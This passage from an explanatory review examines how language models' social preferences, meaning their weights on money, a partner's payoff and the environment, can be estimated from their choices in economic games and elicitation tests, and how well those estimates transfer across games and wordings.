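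Abels and colleagues tested three mid-sized models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played without special instructions (the control condition) and under 24 personas, which were written descriptions of what to care about. One persona described caring only about the environment, and another described wanting the largest possible gap between the payoffs. The researchers planned 1,400 plays across 500 scenarios for each model, persona and game.

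They also gave every agent fifteen tests, mostly adapted from experiments on people, with 220 choices in all. In one test, the agent chooses between keeping a varying number of tokens and sending 10 to an environmental cause. If it switches from sending to keeping once it can keep more than 5, then 5m = 10e, where m and e are its weights on money and the environment, so the environment gets half the weight of money. Weights calculated this way are on the same scale as those inferred from the games.

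The estimates broadly followed the personas' instructions. The correlation between instructed and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. The extreme personas account for much of this agreement. Instructed money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced nearly the same average estimate in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. Even an extreme instruction could give different results in different settings, as with the persona that cared only about the environment:

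| Setting | Estimated weight on the environment |
|---|---|
| Instructed weight | 1 |
| Collective-risk game | 0.985 |
| Elicitation tests | 0.945 |
| Public goods game | 0.879 |
| Common-pool game | 0.423 |

Such departures from the instructions helped to predict new choices, so they were not just estimation error. Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three quarters of each game's scenarios and predicted the rest. The full model generally predicted better than perfect play on the instructed preferences. It also predicted better than a version that kept the instructed preferences and fitted only the failures, by a smaller margin that was significant on every measure in every game. Fitting preferences while assuming nearly perfect play also gave worse predictions than the full model.

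### What the tests miss

Without a persona, the models seemed to have different preferences in the tests and in the games. In the tests, all three gave about as much weight to the partner's money as to their own (s near 0.5), and a high weight to the environment. In every game, s was close to zero and the environment mattered much less.

Different weights can still lead to the same choices, so Abels and colleagues used the model fitted to the tests to predict final-round play. There are no later rounds to plan for, so short-sightedness can't explain errors in these predictions. All three language models still earned more for themselves in all three games than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money although the fitted model predicted a more balanced split.

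One possible reason is that the tests have a passive recipient, while the games have a partner who follows a stated rule and may therefore look like a program. People in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment put almost no weight on a machine's earnings when no person received them, and a language model trained on human writing might make the same distinction. If so, the models' preferences depend on who the partner seems to be, and neither estimate of s is wrong.

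The form of the question also affects which preferences are measured. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles a language model states from the preferences its choices reveal in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the measured difference between the two depends on whether a model may give a neutral answer. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, their stated values agreed much better with their forced choices in concrete cases. When the concrete cases also allowed neutral answers, many models consistently gave them, and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to about zero or below.

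### Which game teaches most about the others?

Abels and colleagues tested transfer by using the preferences and failures they had fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. They compared these predictions with perfect play on the instructed preferences. The table shows whether the transferred model outperformed this benchmark at predicting the agent's most likely action, giving realistic probabilities (calibration), and reproducing the balance of money, inequality and environmental effects.

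| Learned in | Predicted | Action | Calibration | Balance of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective risk | Public goods | Better | Better | Better |
| Collective risk | Common pool | Better, except Qwen | Better | Better |
| Public goods | Collective risk | Better | Better | – |
| Public goods | Common pool | Better, except Qwen | Better | – |
| Common pool | Collective risk | Better | Better | – |
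| Common pool | Public goods | Better, except Muse | Not better | Worse |

The three directions marked with a dash gave mixed results. Log loss was lower than the benchmark's in every direction, but mainly because the benchmark puts almost all its probability on one action, so its loss is large whenever the agent does something else. A fairer benchmark would combine the instructed preferences with a realistic amount of noise. Abels and colleagues used a benchmark like that within games, where it reduced the full model's advantage, but they didn't use it for transfer. They also transferred preferences and failures together, so we can't tell from the predictions how much each contributed.

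Across personas, the preference weights estimated from one game generally correlated with those from another about as strongly as the instructions did, and sometimes more strongly. The elicited weights usually correlated less strongly, especially for money and the environment. So an observer can learn about as much about an agent's preferences in the next game from watching it play one of these games as from reading its instructions.

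Preferences learned from the collective-risk game predicted play in each of the other two games better than preferences learned from the remaining game did, for all three models and on every measure. Abels and colleagues suggest that this is because the collective-risk game resembles both of the others. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the common-pool game.

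The scenarios suggest another reason, which is that some games separate motives more finely than others. In a single round of the public goods game, an agent that puts no weight on inequality or the environment contributes everything if s exceeds a threshold set by the returns, and nothing if s is below it. In scenarios that pay both players at the same rate, the threshold is never above 0.475, so an agent that weighs both players equally (s = 0.5) acts the same as one that cares only about the partner (s = 1). Only scenarios that pay the agent at twice the partner's rate can separate these two agents, and the threshold in those scenarios never exceeds 0.64.

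In the collective-risk game, the thresholds for s reach 0.975. This happens when the partner contributes nothing, the players need 10 tokens to be safe, and falling short carries a 10 percent risk of losing a quarter of what they kept. By contributing all 10 tokens, the agent gives up 9.75 on average to save the partner 0.25, so it will contribute only if it cares almost exclusively about the partner. Less concern is enough when the risk and the possible loss are larger. With a 90 percent risk of losing everything it kept, the agent contributes if s is above 0.1. An agent that starts contributing at a lower risk, with the possible loss held fixed, therefore cares more about its partner.

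In the common-pool game, different motives often lead to similar actions. Suppose the partner's effort is 4 and the agent earns 10 + 0.2x(8 − x) from an effort of x. An egoist chooses 4. An agent that weighs both players equally chooses 2 and earns only 0.8 tokens less, so a little noise can hide the difference. Extraction may also do no environmental harm, because a full stock that regrows by 10 units recovers completely if the players together take 10 or less. Within that limit, a persona that cares only about the environment has no reason to prefer any particular effort. If the language model breaks the tie by earning more, the observer may overestimate how much the persona values money. This could help explain the estimate of 0.423 and why a model learned in the common-pool game predicts the outcomes of the public goods game poorly.

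### What the models assume about opponents

Disclosing the partner's rule removed the confusion between beliefs and preferences that affected the hunters. Outside such an experiment, an observer has to infer agents' beliefs as well as their preferences. Abels and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Nash Trap*, inferred language models' assumptions about their opponents' reasoning from the models' choices in normal-form games.

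Beliefs are easiest to infer when everybody clearly wants the same thing. In a guessing contest, the player closest to a set fraction of the average guess wins, so a player who guesses low probably expects others to guess low. Researchers at HSE University in Moscow ran sixteen versions of this contest with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and collected 50 answers from each model per version, according to PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*. SUFE's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Study* (2026) reports that the models expected people to play more logically than they do, whether the opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists, and often lost as a result. These models are now old, but an observer who assumed their beliefs were accurate would wrongly conclude from the low guesses that they had some motive other than winning.

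The evidence is harder to interpret when players' interests conflict. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) changed the first player's prize in matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. A second player who expects the first to pursue a larger prize should adjust. Answering immediately, Qwen3.8 as second player chose Left 56 percent of the time at one prize size and 52 percent when that prize was doubled, and Nemotron's choices were similar. The paper notes that this fits a player who assumes, as people often do, that the opponent won't respond to the opponent's own prize. But neither model responded significantly to its own prize when it played first, so both may have given little weight to payoffs, in which case their choices would not be evidence of their beliefs. Gemma 4 did respond to its own prize, and as second player it chose Left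 only about 30 percent of the time.

Language models are also better at using a belief about an opponent than at forming one. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested them against simulated opponents whose rules for updating beliefs were known. Giving a model the opponent's beliefs improved its predictions and choices, but asking it to report those beliefs from the history of play didn't consistently help. Agents may therefore behave more consistently when they are given their partner's rule than when they play with a stranger.

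### Preferences or responses to the prompt?

A preference over outcomes should stay the same when the wording changes but the outcomes don't. Abels and colleagues used one description for each game and one text for each persona, so we can't tell from their results whether the estimated weights would change with the wording.

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested the effect of wording directly by writing 40 versions of each of seven decision problems, with identical payoffs but different stories. For each model, they fitted a simple formula linking payoffs to choices under some wordings and compared it with a formula fitted to a new wording. Their measure, total variation distance, is the largest difference that switching formulas could make to any score between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.349 over four language models. The average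 was 0.052 for choosing between lotteries and about 0.2 for games with a payoff table, but 0.464 for public goods and 0.525 for dividing money with a stranger. Estimates of altruism come mostly from the last two kinds of problem.

This is a worst case, and it can be large even if the two formulas predict only slightly different choices. In a separate check, adding the wording to a model that already included the payoffs explained only another 7.6 percent of the variation in choices on average, or 3.4 percent when the language models reasoned step by step. Reasoning reduced the effect of wording by about 80 percent in games with a payoff table but increased it by 21 percent in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other may reject it. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, was among the most stable that Dong and colleagues tested, but they tested it only on lotteries,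 the guessing contest and payoff tables, not on the social problems in which wording mattered most.

A language model can appear altruistic only because of what its actions are called. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had older open models play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Three of the models cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning. If an observer ignores future rounds and assumes a player puts weight s on the other player's payoff and 1 − s on its own, this implies that 3 > 5(1 − s), so s must be above 0.4. The cooperation persisted when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, but not when they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral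 labels.

Explicit payoffs can make agents seem more selfish. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added them to realistic dilemmas, equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points across 14 models, and choices that were best for everyone together fell by 10.6. Abels and colleagues' games state payoffs explicitly, so the same agents might seem less selfish in a dilemma described only in words.

Newer evidence gives more support for stable preferences, at least in formal games. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Gemma 4 and three frontier models reasoned before answering twelve differently worded versions of matching pennies. When the payoffs favoured one action, wording made a significant difference in only 3 of 42 comparisons, about as many as would be expected by chance. But the models may have been stable because they calculated the answer correctly, in which case their stability reveals little about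 how they would weigh their own payoff against somebody else's.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty language models from ten providers to perform the tasks they chose. Their choices therefore had real consequences for them, unlike choices over tokens in a game. The models preferred similar questions and kinds of work, which similar training could explain. The study only covered choices of tasks, so it doesn't show that the models would treat a partner the same way from one game to the next.

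The two readings are hard to separate in Abels and colleagues' persona experiments because the agents had the same instructions in every game. An agent told to care about equality can follow that instruction each time without having any preference of its own. This may not matter for prediction, provided the instruction stays in place. The control condition is a better test of the models' own preferences, but its evidence is mixed. The models were selfish in all three games but weighed both players about equally in the tests. A fixed weight on other people's money can't explain both results, though a rule such as "earn as much as possible in a game, but share when asked to divide money" could. An observer would then have to predict whether the model will treat a new situation as a game. An experiment could test this by changing the game and the wording together, for example by fitting a preference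 model to choices in a collective-risk game about flood defences and using it to predict choices in a common-pool game about shared computing time.
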